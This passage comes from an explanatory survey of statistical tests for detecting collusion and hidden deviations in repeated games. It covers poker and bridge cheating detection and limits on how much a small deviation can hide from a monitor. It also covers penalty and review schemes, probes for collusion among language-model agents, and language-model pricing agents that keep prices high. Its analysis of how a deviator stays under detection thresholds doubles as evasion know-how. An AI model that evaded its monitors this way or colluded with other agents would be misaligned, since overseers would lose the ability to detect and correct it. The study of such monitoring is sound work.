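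It also needs a lot of play. The colluders still stood out with 100,000 hands per group of three. Mazrooei and colleagues compare this with the more than 400,000 hands online professionals often play in a year, but each pair's score was an average over 12 groups, so it used 1.2 million hands.

### From bridge clubs to language models

Bridge partners may not tell each other what cards they hold, but online players can do so by phone. Yan (2010), in *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge*, challenged AI researchers to detect this collusion from game records as accurately as human masters can. The American Contract Bridge League has since adopted a system called EDGAR for online games. ACBL (2024) describes it to members as "simply a tool for flagging suspicious activity".

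EDGAR uses rules based on bridge logic. One rule covers players who open the play with a low card from a suit in which they hold the king but no card next to it. This gamble tends to work if the partner has the ace or queen. If it almost always works for a pair, they probably have information they shouldn't have. The EDGAR Association's *What Does EDGAR Actually Do?* explains that the system combines many such clues over hundreds or thousands of deals, and compares how well they fit normal play and collusion. The system doesn't give a probability of cheating, and an analyst reviews every report that points strongly to collusion.

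The EDGAR Association first checks each rule on a small set of known cheaters and an equal number of pairs it considers innocent, then runs the rule on thousands of pairs to look for false positives. Because the known cheaters were already caught, the first check is less informative about pairs who cheat rarely or subtly.

Screening so many pairs will also make some innocent ones look suspicious. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* gives odds of 1 in 741 for a result three standard deviations above normal, and says these odds must be adjusted for the number of players examined. Among 10,000 innocent pairs, about 13 would do that well by luck.

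Colluders are even harder to detect when nobody has prescribed how they should play. Two programs in a prisoner's dilemma tournament can recognise each other by their opening moves, and then one can sacrifice its own score to raise the other's. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that such collusion is essentially undetectable if an honest program could reasonably make the moves that trigger it.

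Recent work on language models uses evidence beyond the moves. In one scenario from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), a model playing blackjack bets according to disguised signals from a card-counting partner and has instructions to chat like a normal gambler. The proposed detectors combine the internal activations of all the models at the table.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests whether such a monitor can identify the colluders in a group. The agents discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote, and the monitor scores each agent separately. The honest comparison groups include agents who coordinate openly or for legitimate reasons, and agents who receive instructions to collude but refuse. If the monitor flags these agents, it has detected coordination or the presence of the instructions rather than collusion, and it would produce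 false accusations much as the poker scores did with accidental colluders.

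## How much harm can a small deviation do before it is noticed, and do penalties help?

An agent that deviates only slightly can evade every test described so far for a long time. But a slight deviation achieves little, and the observer can calculate how much harm could have gone unnoticed.

### Why hidden gains grow slowly

As in the grid experiments, suppose an agent gives some other strategy a weight of ε. If the other players don't react, its expected gain is ε times what it would gain by always using that strategy, and any harm to the other players shrinks in the same proportion. For small ε, the KL divergence again shrinks quadratically, roughly as cε², where c depends on the two strategies.

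Over n rounds, the agent therefore gains nεg, where g is the gain per round from deviating fully, and leaves about ncε² nats of evidence. If the evidence is to stay below K nats, ε can be at most √(K/(cn)), so the total gain is at most

g √(Kn/c).

A record that is a hundred times as long can hide only ten times as much gain.

For example, suppose the agent's opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A win pays 1 point and a loss costs 1. Always playing paper earns 0.1 points per round, or 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds, while the prescribed strategy earns nothing on average. In this case c is 1, so 0.1 nats of evidence over 10,000 rounds allows an ε of about 0.003. The agent can use the exploiting strategy in only about 32 of the 10,000 rounds, and gains about 3 points. (It could gain 3.7 by playing paper only in place of scissors, which is the most that this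 much evidence allows.)

| Rounds | Gain from always playing paper | Gain with 0.1 nats of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 32 |

Luck alone typically moves the score by about 80 points in 10,000 rounds, so neither player would notice a gain of 3.

By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions of records with KL divergence K have a total variation distance of at most √(K/2). That distance is the largest possible gap between any test's power and its false-alarm rate. With K = 0.1 nats, the gap is at most 0.22, so a test that falsely flags 5% of complying agents can detect this deviator at most 27% of the time. At the same false-alarm rate, the best test for this particular deviation would detect it only about 12% of the time.

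An agent that accepts a greater risk can gain more, but still not much. If the observer knows the form of the deviation and raises the alarm at a likelihood ratio of 100, an agent that always plays paper triggers it after five rounds and gains half a point on average. With ε = 0.1, the agent gains about 5 points before the alarm. With ε = 0.01, it gains about 46, but over 46,000 rounds. An agent whose deviation takes 10,000 rounds on average to trigger the alarm gains about 21 points by then.

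Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that when an adversary scales the size of its deviation to the detector, CUSUM's detection delay can grow in proportion to γ, the mean time between false alarms, rather than to log γ.

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always stays within total variation distance ε of the prescribed strategy can gain at most ε per round by deviating. Capitaine and colleagues use this limit to justify ignoring small deviations.

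This is reassuring only if the stakes are moderate, because the hidden gain is proportional to g. The number of agents also matters. If 100 copies of an agent each hide a gain of 3 points from separate tests, together they gain about 300 points. An observer who pools their records has a million moves and 10 nats of evidence, enough to detect the deviation about 98% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate. Pooling works this well only if the copies all deviate in the same way.

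### When the observer is unsure what compliance looks like

The square-root limit depends on the observer knowing the exact probabilities that compliance would produce. Often the observer knows only a range of possible probabilities, because the record also depends on something nobody has measured. The null hypothesis is then composite, meaning it contains more than one distribution.

Evidence against a composite null builds up only as fast as the KL divergence between the deviation's distribution and the closest distribution in the null. If a deviation has exactly the same distribution as one the null permits, no evidence builds up, and the hidden gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

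*Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Bahrani and Weinberg, 2023) shows that a profitable deviation from the Bitcoin protocol can look exactly like honest play on a slower network.

Suppose two agents agree to cooperate over an unreliable connection that turns some attempts to cooperate into defections. The true error rate is 2%, but the observer knows only that it is at most 10%. An agent can then defect deliberately in about 8% of rounds, and its record will still look like honest play over a bad connection. If each defection gains 1 point, the agent gains about 800 points in 10,000 rounds and 80,000 in a million.

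The observer can reduce this by measuring the connection independently. If 10,000 test messages produce 200 errors, the error rate is very likely to be below 2.4%. The agent can then hide deliberate defections in only about 0.4% of rounds, which amounts to about 40 points over 10,000 rounds. The agent must not handle the test messages, because an observer who estimated the error rate from the agent's own record would count its deliberate defections as errors.

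### Convictions that depend on the record

Some deviations will always be too small to prove, but an observer who can impose penalties may not need proof. A player is deterred if the expected penalty is greater than the gain from deviating, and even a weak test can make the expected penalty large enough.

*An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) studies offences that people sometimes commit by accident, such as forgetting to declare some income or parking with a permit that expired yesterday. The authorities can see the offence but not whether it was deliberate. If they deal with each person only once, they must either punish honest mistakes or let deliberate offences go unpunished. If they deal with the same person repeatedly, they can use that person's record.

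Suppose that an honest person commits the offence by accident in a share α of periods. Under Rubinstein's policy, the authorities punish a new offence only if the share of the previous t periods with an offence is greater than

α + √(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t),

where k is any constant greater than 1. With an accident rate of 10% and k = 1.1, the cutoff is 15.5% after 100 periods, 10.7% after 10,000 and 10.07% after a million.

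The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a long-run average deviates from its expected value. An honest person's record exceeds the cutoff only finitely many times, so the authorities eventually stop punishing that person. Anyone else whose record is above the cutoff faces punishment for every further offence, so offending is worse than complying until the record improves. Rubinstein proves that nobody can do better in the long run than an honest person.

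The tolerance has to shrink, but not too quickly. If it stayed at one percentage point forever, people could deliberately offend in an extra 0.5% of periods, and the authorities would punish them only finitely many times. With no tolerance at all, the authorities would keep punishing honest people forever. Any tolerance that shrinks to zero more slowly than Rubinstein's also works.

People can still commit some extra offences by staying just below the cutoff. In the example, they can commit about 66 in 10,000 periods and 720 in a million, so the number again grows at nearly the same rate as the square root of the record's length. This doesn't matter in Rubinstein's model, because the players care only about their long-run average payoffs, and the extra offences become a negligible share of the total.

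The policy also requires an accurate estimate of the accident rate. If the authorities think it is 12% when it is really 10%, people can deliberately offend in about 2% of periods forever. The unreliable connection example has the same weakness, and a penalty does not fix it.

### Periodic reviews

A drop in a long-run average will not deter people who care more about the present than the distant future. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, therefore considers reviews of limited length. An employer sees whether a worker succeeds in each round, but not how hard the worker tries. The employer pays a constant wage for R rounds and then counts the successes. If the count falls short of the number expected from full effort by at most B, the worker passes and a new review begins. If the worker fails, both sides stop cooperating for M rounds before the next review.

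Suppose a review lasts 1,000 rounds, a compliant worker succeeds half the time, and the pass mark is 450 successes. The compliant worker fails only about 0.07% of reviews. A worker who succeeds 48% of the time fails about 3% of reviews, so this deviation usually goes undetected.

A large enough penalty can still deter this deviation. Suppose the worker saves effort worth 1 unit for each expected success they give up. Working at 48% then saves 20 units per review and raises the risk of failing the review by about 2.6 percentage points, so the deviation is unprofitable if the penalty exceeds about 770 units. With a penalty of 770, a compliant worker loses on average only about half a unit per review to wrongful penalties.

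A success rate of 48.8% would still be profitable, because it saves 12 units and adds much less risk. Deterring even the smallest reduction in effort would take a penalty of about 6,500 units, and a compliant worker would then lose about 4.5 units per review to wrongful penalties. Smaller deviations take larger penalties to deter because the pass mark is so far below normal performance that slightly less effort hardly changes the risk of failing.

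These calculations assume that the worker keeps the same success rate throughout the review. Radner points out that a worker who has already reached the pass mark has no reason to keep trying. A compliant worker reaches 450 successes after about 900 rounds on average, and can then do nothing for the last 100 without added risk. No penalty, however large, can prevent this. A worker who is too far behind to pass also has no reason to keep trying.

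Longer reviews reduce the problem because chance variation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the margin can be a smaller share of the total. But they also delay the penalty. The table shows this for three reviews, each of which a compliant worker fails less than 0.1% of the time. The last column assumes that the worker values each round at 99.9% of the one before.

| Rounds in the review | Pass mark | Share of rounds left after reaching it | Value at the start of a 1-unit penalty at the end |
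|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 10% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 4,840 | 3% | 0.00005 |

The longest review gives the worker the least opportunity to slack off, but at its start the worker has almost no reason to care about the result. Longer reviews therefore help only if the worker is patient enough.

Radner proves that when both sides are patient enough, reviews can bring their payoffs arbitrarily close to an efficient outcome, where neither could do better without the other doing worse. He makes the margin grow faster than √R but more slowly than R, so as reviews get longer, a compliant worker's risk of failing tends to zero, and so does the margin as a share of the review. The penalty's length grows in proportion to R.

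To discourage coasting, Radner suggests giving the worker a share of the proceeds from successes above the pass mark. To discourage giving up, he suggests making the penalty longer for workers who miss the mark by more. He expects these changes to improve efficiency but doesn't prove that they achieve the best possible result.

An employer might also hide the score, so that the worker doesn't know when it is safe to stop. *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that this secrecy has limited benefits. More outcomes are possible when a principal or mediator observes performance privately than when everyone sees it. But under a condition that lets observers tell different players' deviations apart, the efficiency loss shrinks at the same rate in both cases, up to a constant factor, as the players become more patient.

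### Slow detection weakens the threat

The effect of delay is easiest to see when the punishment is permanent. Suppose that cooperating earns 2 per round, cheating earns 3 until the other players detect it, and everyone earns 0 after that. Let δ be the discount factor, the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If detection takes τ rounds, cheating doesn't pay as long as

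3(1 − δ^τ) ≤ 2, or δ^τ ≥ 1/3.

When detection takes one round, a discount factor of 1/3 is enough. When it takes 100 rounds, the discount factor must be at least 0.989, and when it takes 10,000, at least 0.99989.

Capitaine and colleagues prove a general version of this result for players who use anytime-valid tests and punish permanently after an alarm. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, players who comply keep at least 99% of the payoff they agreed on. No player can then gain much from an unchanging deviation, because a large one brings punishment too soon and a small one gains too little. But tolerating only smaller deviations increases the detection time, so the players must also be more patient.

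Their batch version, which also covers deviations that change over time, has to balance accuracy against delay much as Radner's reviews do. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players test each other's frequencies in every batch, and raise the alarm if the absolute differences from the prescribed frequencies add up to 0.1 or more. To keep the probability of a false alarm below 1% per batch, their formula requires about 3,200 rounds in each batch. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a deviator who passes the test can gain at most

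0.1 + 3(1 − δ^L)

per round, where L is the number of rounds in a batch. The 0.1 covers deviations that stay within the tolerance. The rest covers a player who uses the most valuable actions early in the batch and evens out the frequencies later, which pays because earlier payoffs are worth more.

With a discount factor of 0.9999, this limit is about 0.92, which is almost useless when payoffs can't exceed 1. With 0.99999, it is about 0.19. The formula is conservative, so shorter batches might work in practice, but players must be very patient for the guarantee to be useful.

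### Punishing players who have complied

Radner's employer will eventually penalise a worker who has done nothing wrong. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that such penalties can be necessary for cooperation. In their model, the members of a cartel agree to limit their output, but each sees only its own output and the market price. A low price could mean that someone has secretly produced too much, or just that demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a set level, all members increase their output for a fixed number of periods, which reduces everyone's profits.

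In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes all of these price wars. The members may be fairly sure of this, but they still have to carry out the punishment, because if they forgave low prices, each could gain by secretly producing more.

Deterrence therefore keeps causing some wrongful punishment, which better information can reduce. In *Transforming Monitoring Structures with Resilient Encoders*, Le Treust and Lasaulce (2012) start from two extreme cases of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Patient players can sustain cooperation if they see all of each other's actions, but if they see none, the only equilibrium outcome is for both to defect.

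Le Treust and Lasaulce add a third party that observes every action and broadcasts a signal to all the players. The signal can take only a limited number of values in each round, so the third party has to compress the record, and it can leave out whatever the players can work out from their own observations. Le Treust and Lasaulce derive a number of signal values that is enough for every player to reconstruct all the actions with a very small chance of error, even if one player deviates in a way nobody expected. The players learn the actions only after a delay, because the third party encodes them in blocks. The method also depends on the third party seeing every action and reporting honestly.

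### Inspectors who announce their test

An inspector must decide what rate of false alarms to accept. The usual 5% is a convention, but the inspector can use game theory to derive a rate from the gains and losses of the party under inspection, the inspectee. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study an inspector who announces the test in advance and commits to using it. The inspectee then decides whether to comply. International safeguards, such as checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material, often work this way.

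Let d be the inspectee's gain from a violation that the inspector misses, b the cost of being caught, and f the smaller cost of a false alarm. If the test has a false-alarm rate α and misses a violation with probability β, the inspectee complies as long as

−b(1 − β) + dβ ≤ −fα.

The left side is the expected payoff from violating, and the right side is the expected payoff from complying. For each false-alarm rate, the inspector looks for the test with the lowest β against the hardest violation to detect. The inspector then chooses the lowest false-alarm rate at which the inspectee still complies.

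Suppose an inspector watches 100 moves of rock-paper-scissors and wants to deter the rock-heavy player, who gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 2 if caught. The inspector has to catch the player more than a third of the time. Raising the alarm at 52 or more rocks is enough, because it catches the player 38% of the time. A complying player triggers this alarm about once in 11,000 records. The 5% test from earlier, which raises the alarm at 42 rocks, catches the rock-heavy player more than twice as often but raises a false alarm for about 500 times as many complying players.

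If the penalty for being caught is 9 instead of 2, the inspector needs to catch only about one violator in ten. The inspector can then wait for 56 rocks before raising the alarm, a count that a complying player reaches about three times in a million. Larger penalties therefore allow fewer false accusations, although each false accusation does more harm.

The inspector must commit in advance to acting on an alarm. Since the inspectee complies in equilibrium, every alarm is false, just as every price war in Green and Porter's cartel is a response to weak demand. An inspector who could reconsider would therefore prefer to ignore the alarm and avoid the loss from acting on it. But if the inspectee expected that, it would gain by violating.

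In Avenhaus and Okada's main example, an inspectee who decides to divert material must divert a fixed total amount and can only choose how to spread it over time. The rock-heavy player in the example above also has just two options. With a free choice, that player could favour rock slightly less, which would lower the gain but greatly reduce the risk of reaching 52 rocks. The inspector would then have to check every possible size of violation, and deterring the smallest ones could require many more false alarms or a much larger penalty.

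When monitoring has no fixed end and both sides discount the future only slightly, Avenhaus and Okada replace the two error rates with the average time to a false alarm and the average time to detection. The inspector minimises the average time to detection for a given average time between false alarms, the same criterion statisticians use to judge CUSUM. The payoffs determine how long the average time between false alarms should be.

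The inspector doesn't always need to know these payoffs. For a given false-alarm rate, the best test in their fixed-length model depends only on the probabilities of the observations. The payoffs matter only for choosing the rate, and even then the inspector needs only the ratios b/f and d/f. This helps because an inspector can often model the measurements much better than the inspectee's motives.

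### Tests inside proofs that equilibria exist

Mathematicians also use statistical tests to prove that certain games have equilibria. In *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*, Munk and Solan (2020) study games that continue until some combination of actions ends them. The players receive nothing until then, and their payoffs depend on which actions ended the game. They also see a public random signal in each round, which they can use to coordinate.

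In one part of Munk and Solan's proof, a player has to mix two actions in fixed proportions while the game continues, but might gain by using one of them more often. The other players therefore compare how often the player uses each action with the prescribed frequencies. If the difference becomes too large, they switch to strategies that hold the deviator's payoff down.

The game might end before the other players have seen enough moves to detect a deviation. To prevent this, Munk and Solan make every player less likely to take an action that could end the game, while keeping the relative chances of the different endings almost the same. The game then lasts long enough for the test to work, and the expected payoffs hardly change because they depend on how the game ends, not when. Munk and Solan prove that no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating from the resulting strategies.

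Slowing the game down hardly hurts these players because they are extremely patient. Radner's employer has less freedom to lengthen a review, because an impatient worker would stop caring about the result.

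## Can such tests show that pricing algorithms have stopped competing?

The threat of punishment that sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can also keep two sellers' prices high. Their prices are then an equilibrium of the repeated game, so a test for deviations from that equilibrium will not flag them. An auditor who wants to know whether sellers are competing must first decide which equilibrium to compare their pricing with.

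### Two sellers and two benchmarks

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example with two sellers, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2 per unit. In each round, a buyer arrives who values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if both products are priced above their value to the buyer. If the sellers set prices in steps of 0.05, their average profits per round are as follows.

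| | Prices of sellers 1 and 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-period equilibrium | 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.1595 | 0.1142 |
| Both charge more | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.1694 | 0.1221 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 0.50 and 0.65 | 0.1755 | 0.1063 |
| Seller 2 undercuts | 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.1500 | 0.1295 |

At the higher prices, each seller could earn more in a single round by undercutting. But suppose both would return to the lower prices for good after any undercutting. Seller 1 would then gain 0.0061 once by undercutting and lose 0.0099 in every later round, while seller 2 would gain 0.0074 once and lose 0.0079 in every later round. If both sellers value the next round at least half as much as the current one, neither will undercut.

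The higher prices therefore pass a test based on the repeated game and fail one based on a single round. Hartline and colleagues use the single-round test, and regard equilibria that rely on punishing price cuts as collusive. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) uses another benchmark, in which the firms' moves are the settings of their pricing algorithms. It compares the observed prices with simulated ones to test whether those settings are a Nash equilibrium. An auditor using this benchmark objects to a high price only if one of the firms would gain by changing its algorithm's settings.

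The one-period benchmark also addresses an old legal problem. Sellers who keep prices high without an agreement do not break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and American courts generally require evidence of one. Judge Stephen Breyer wrote in 1988 that it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for such pricing, because a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. The one-period benchmark makes that order precise by requiring each seller to choose the best price given what the others are charging now.

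### How algorithms arrive at high prices

Much of the concern about pricing algorithms comes from simulations that Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published in 2020. The simulated programs set prices by Q-learning. Each program estimated the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the previous round's prices. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another. The programs learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices and then slowly raising them again, although nobody had programmed them to. Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that inspecting the source code of such programs would reveal no intent to collude.

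High prices do not prove that the programs use threats, however. Banchio and Skrzypacz found in 2022 that Q-learning can produce high prices even when the programs have no memory of the previous round and so cannot punish anyone. These programs wrongly treat the profit from each price as if it came from a fixed distribution, but it depends on a competitor that is also learning. In simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, a similar program reached competitive prices once it was given the profit that every other price would have earned. Some researchers also dispute how reliably Calvano's programs learn to collude.

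The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's pricing behaviour. To separate the effect of the software from the reasons for adopting it, they used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters. The working-paper version reports that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

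This pattern is what one would expect if the algorithms had stopped competing. But margins alone cannot show whether the software learned to punish price cuts or failed to discover that cutting prices would be profitable.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, so many firms are unlikely to use it. Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language-model agents set prices in a market like Calvano's. Each agent saw all past prices and its own sales, and was told in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

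The agents quickly reached prices well above the one-period equilibrium. Small differences in their instructions mattered a lot. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a monopolist would earn.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues examined the reasoning that the agents wrote before choosing prices. They rewound a session and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. After a competitor set a low price, the agents also tended to set low prices for several rounds, as they would if they were punishing the competitor. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main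 results still hold with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

Reading a pricing agent's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect that it has stopped competing. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model's reasoning openly described an intention to cooperate, but the model whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions also kept prices above the one-period equilibrium.

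It is less clear how often real markets would produce these results. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most studies cover only two sellers, although theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in patience between agents also undermine high prices, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting.

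### Measuring a seller's regret

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing each seller separately. For every round, the auditor needs the price the seller charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability its algorithm assigned to each possible price. The auditor doesn't need the source code or the other sellers' prices.

With these data, the auditor estimates the seller's calibrated regret, also called swap regret:

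R = max_σ (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)],

where T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price p, and c is its cost. The rule σ replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged 0.60, charge 0.50 instead". If seller 1 charges 0.60 in every round and seller 2 charges 0.65, this is the best replacement and the regret is 0.0061.

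The payoff-based sequential test described earlier is too lenient for sellers with private information, because it compares a player's choices with a single fixed alternative. Suppose seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges these buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, and seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per round, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with the best single price, so it has no regret relative to any single price. But it could earn another 0.013 per round by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66. Calibrated regret includes this missed gain. Hotels that raise prices together on busy days have no calibrated regret, as long as each hotel's price is the best response to the demand it faces.

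*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weaker standard can fail even without private information. In its example, one seller manipulates a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has lasting regret about not using a single fixed price.

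The auditor has to estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge in a given round. Suppose the algorithm charges 0.50 in a random 1% of rounds and sells a unit in 44% of them. The auditor counts each of these sales as 1/0.01 = 100 and every other round as zero. The average is 0.01 × 0.44 × 100 = 0.44, which is the correct sales rate. The method still works if the probability of charging 0.50 changes from round to round, because the auditor divides each sale by the probability in that round. But each observation of a rare price has a very large weight, so the estimate is noisy.

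The original audit required sellers to try every price occasionally. The refined audit lets them avoid some prices, but the auditor then assumes those prices would have earned the most that is consistent with the data. Since a higher price cannot increase sales, the auditor assumes that an unused price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller used. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.

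Suppose seller 2 always charges 0.55. Seller 1 can then safely avoid prices below 0.30 and above 0.75, because even under the auditor's assumptions those prices would earn less than a price of 0.50 would. But if seller 1 charged 0.50 every time, it would fail the audit despite making the best possible choice, because the auditor would have to assume that it could have sold just as much at 0.95. A language-model agent that settled on one price would have the same problem.

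### What passing means, and how much data it takes

The auditor also doesn't know the seller's cost, so the audit uses whichever cost in a plausible range gives the lowest regret. A seller passes if this regret, plus a margin for estimation error, is at most 2r, where r is the regret the auditor is willing to accept. Passing means the seller's prices were close to the best response for some plausible cost. Failing doesn't prove collusion, because a seller who prices badly without colluding will also fail. Hartline and colleagues consider it acceptable to fail such sellers, since good pricing algorithms are readily available.

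For k possible prices, a highest price p̄ and an error probability α, the audit is reliable after

T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where π is the lowest probability the algorithm gives to any price it uses. In this case, a seller with regret of at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability.

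In the two-seller example there are 19 prices, from 0.05 to 0.95. To catch seller 1's regret of 0.006, the auditor must set r at about 0.003. If the algorithm gives each price a probability of at least 0.2% and the allowed error is 5%, the formula requires about 170 trillion rounds. Trying unusual prices more often would reduce this number, but at 1% per price, these trials alone would cost a perfectly competitive seller about 0.012 per round, so it would fail the audit.

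Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data, and suggest using it in online markets with very frequent transactions. They also simulated Q-learning sellers for a million rounds and obtained useful estimates of regret, so the formula probably greatly overstates how much data is needed. However, the audit's margin for error comes from the same calculation. For those simulated sellers, it would be about 150 at a 5% error rate, even though no price in that market exceeds 0.95. No seller could pass the formal audit on that record, however competitive its prices. The method needs a much tighter margin before a regulator could use it in most markets.

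### Sellers whose costs might be higher

More data would not solve the problem of unknown costs. In the same simulation, which Hartline and colleagues ran 100 times, the sellers usually settled on the higher prices of 0.60 and 0.65. At seller 1's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, above an example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was about 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost plausible would have passed the seller.

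This is because a price of 0.60 would be the best response for a seller with a cost of about 0.26. From prices and sales alone, an efficient seller that charges too much looks like an inefficient seller that charges the right amount. The earlier example of the unreliable connection had the same weakness, since a player could hide deliberate defections within the range of plausible errors.

Hartline and colleagues therefore suggest combining the audit with an investigation into what costs are reasonable in the market. American antitrust law already treats some practices as illegal in themselves and requires courts to judge others in context. A fixed limit on regret would make exceeding it illegal in itself, while an inquiry into costs is part of judging a practice in context. They also suggest requiring pricing software from outside vendors to record the cost each seller enters.

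### High prices without threats

A more basic objection is that high prices can persist even when one seller has no regret. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study two sellers with no costs who charge between 0 and 1. The cheaper one makes the sale, so competition should push prices close to zero. The first seller uses a learning algorithm whose regret tends to zero. The second draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever the first does, so it cannot make threats.

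Suppose the second seller picks its price uniformly between 0 and 1. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its algorithm will learn to charge 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. The second seller then makes the sale whenever its own price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8 on average. Buyers pay an average of 3/8, far above the competitive price.

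The second seller can do better by choosing its price distribution carefully. If its price exceeds p with probability 1/(ep) for every p between 1/e and 1, where e ≈ 2.718, any price in that range earns the first seller about 0.37. A small adjustment to the distribution makes a price near 1 slightly more profitable than the rest, so the first seller's algorithm learns to charge that. The second seller also earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average. If the first seller's algorithm has vanishing calibrated regret, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats.

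Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch the second seller. When the first seller charges almost 1, the second could earn almost 1 instead of 0.37 by always charging slightly less, so its regret is very large. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues accept the result that prices would be competitive if both sellers had vanishing calibrated regret.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, adds that the example is not collusion, because collusion requires at least two participants and the first seller is only responding as well as it can to the prices it faces. He agrees that the outcome is not competitive, and that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a manipulative seller from a naive one who has never tried to find the best price. He concludes that regulation must cover both, which may be difficult in practice.

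The reply rebuts the claim that low regret is a useless standard, but only if the regulator audits every seller. A firm that voluntarily adopts an approved algorithm can pass every audit and still profit from high prices in its market.

### What authorities have done

Competition authorities became much more active on algorithmic pricing in 2025 and 2026, but their laws and cases mainly concern shared information. On 2 March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced an investigation into Hilton, IHG and Marriott. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, the CMA suspects the hotel chains of sharing sensitive information through a pricing tool run by CoStar, which is also under investigation. In the United States, the Justice Department has settled with RealPage, which it accused of letting landlords share confidential data through its rent-setting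 software.

Loyens & Loeff's *Heightened antitrust scrutiny of algorithms and AI* describes a blog post in which the CMA explained that it also actively screens for coordination that firms have not reported. EU law may reach further than US law. A lawyer interviewed in Financier Worldwide's *Algorithmic collusion* (2026) explains that the EU's ban on "concerted practices" covers a meeting of minds that removes uncertainty between competitors, even without a formal agreement.

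Firms cannot expect to escape responsibility by blaming their software. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department told companies in a 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But none of these authorities appears to have adopted a regret-based audit, and the main proposals for one still come from academics.

*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) criticises laws that California and New York passed in 2025, a bill in Congress and the remedies the Justice Department sought for trying to suppress communication between algorithms or require them to act independently. Learning algorithms respond to one another's past behaviour, so their prices can become correlated and contain useful information even if nobody intends this. The paper proves that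 for a broad class of algorithms, there are games in which sellers cannot eliminate their calibrated regret without generating such information. A rule against all such information could therefore prohibit algorithms that compete well.

The theorem is weaker than this policy conclusion. It uses specially constructed games and doesn't show that ordinary markets have the same property. It also doesn't imply that competitors need to pool confidential data through a common vendor, as the authorities allege they did in the hotel and RealPage cases. A regulator could ban such pooling and still audit each seller's regret to address high prices that arise without explicit sharing.

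## What would it take to monitor deployed AI agents this way?

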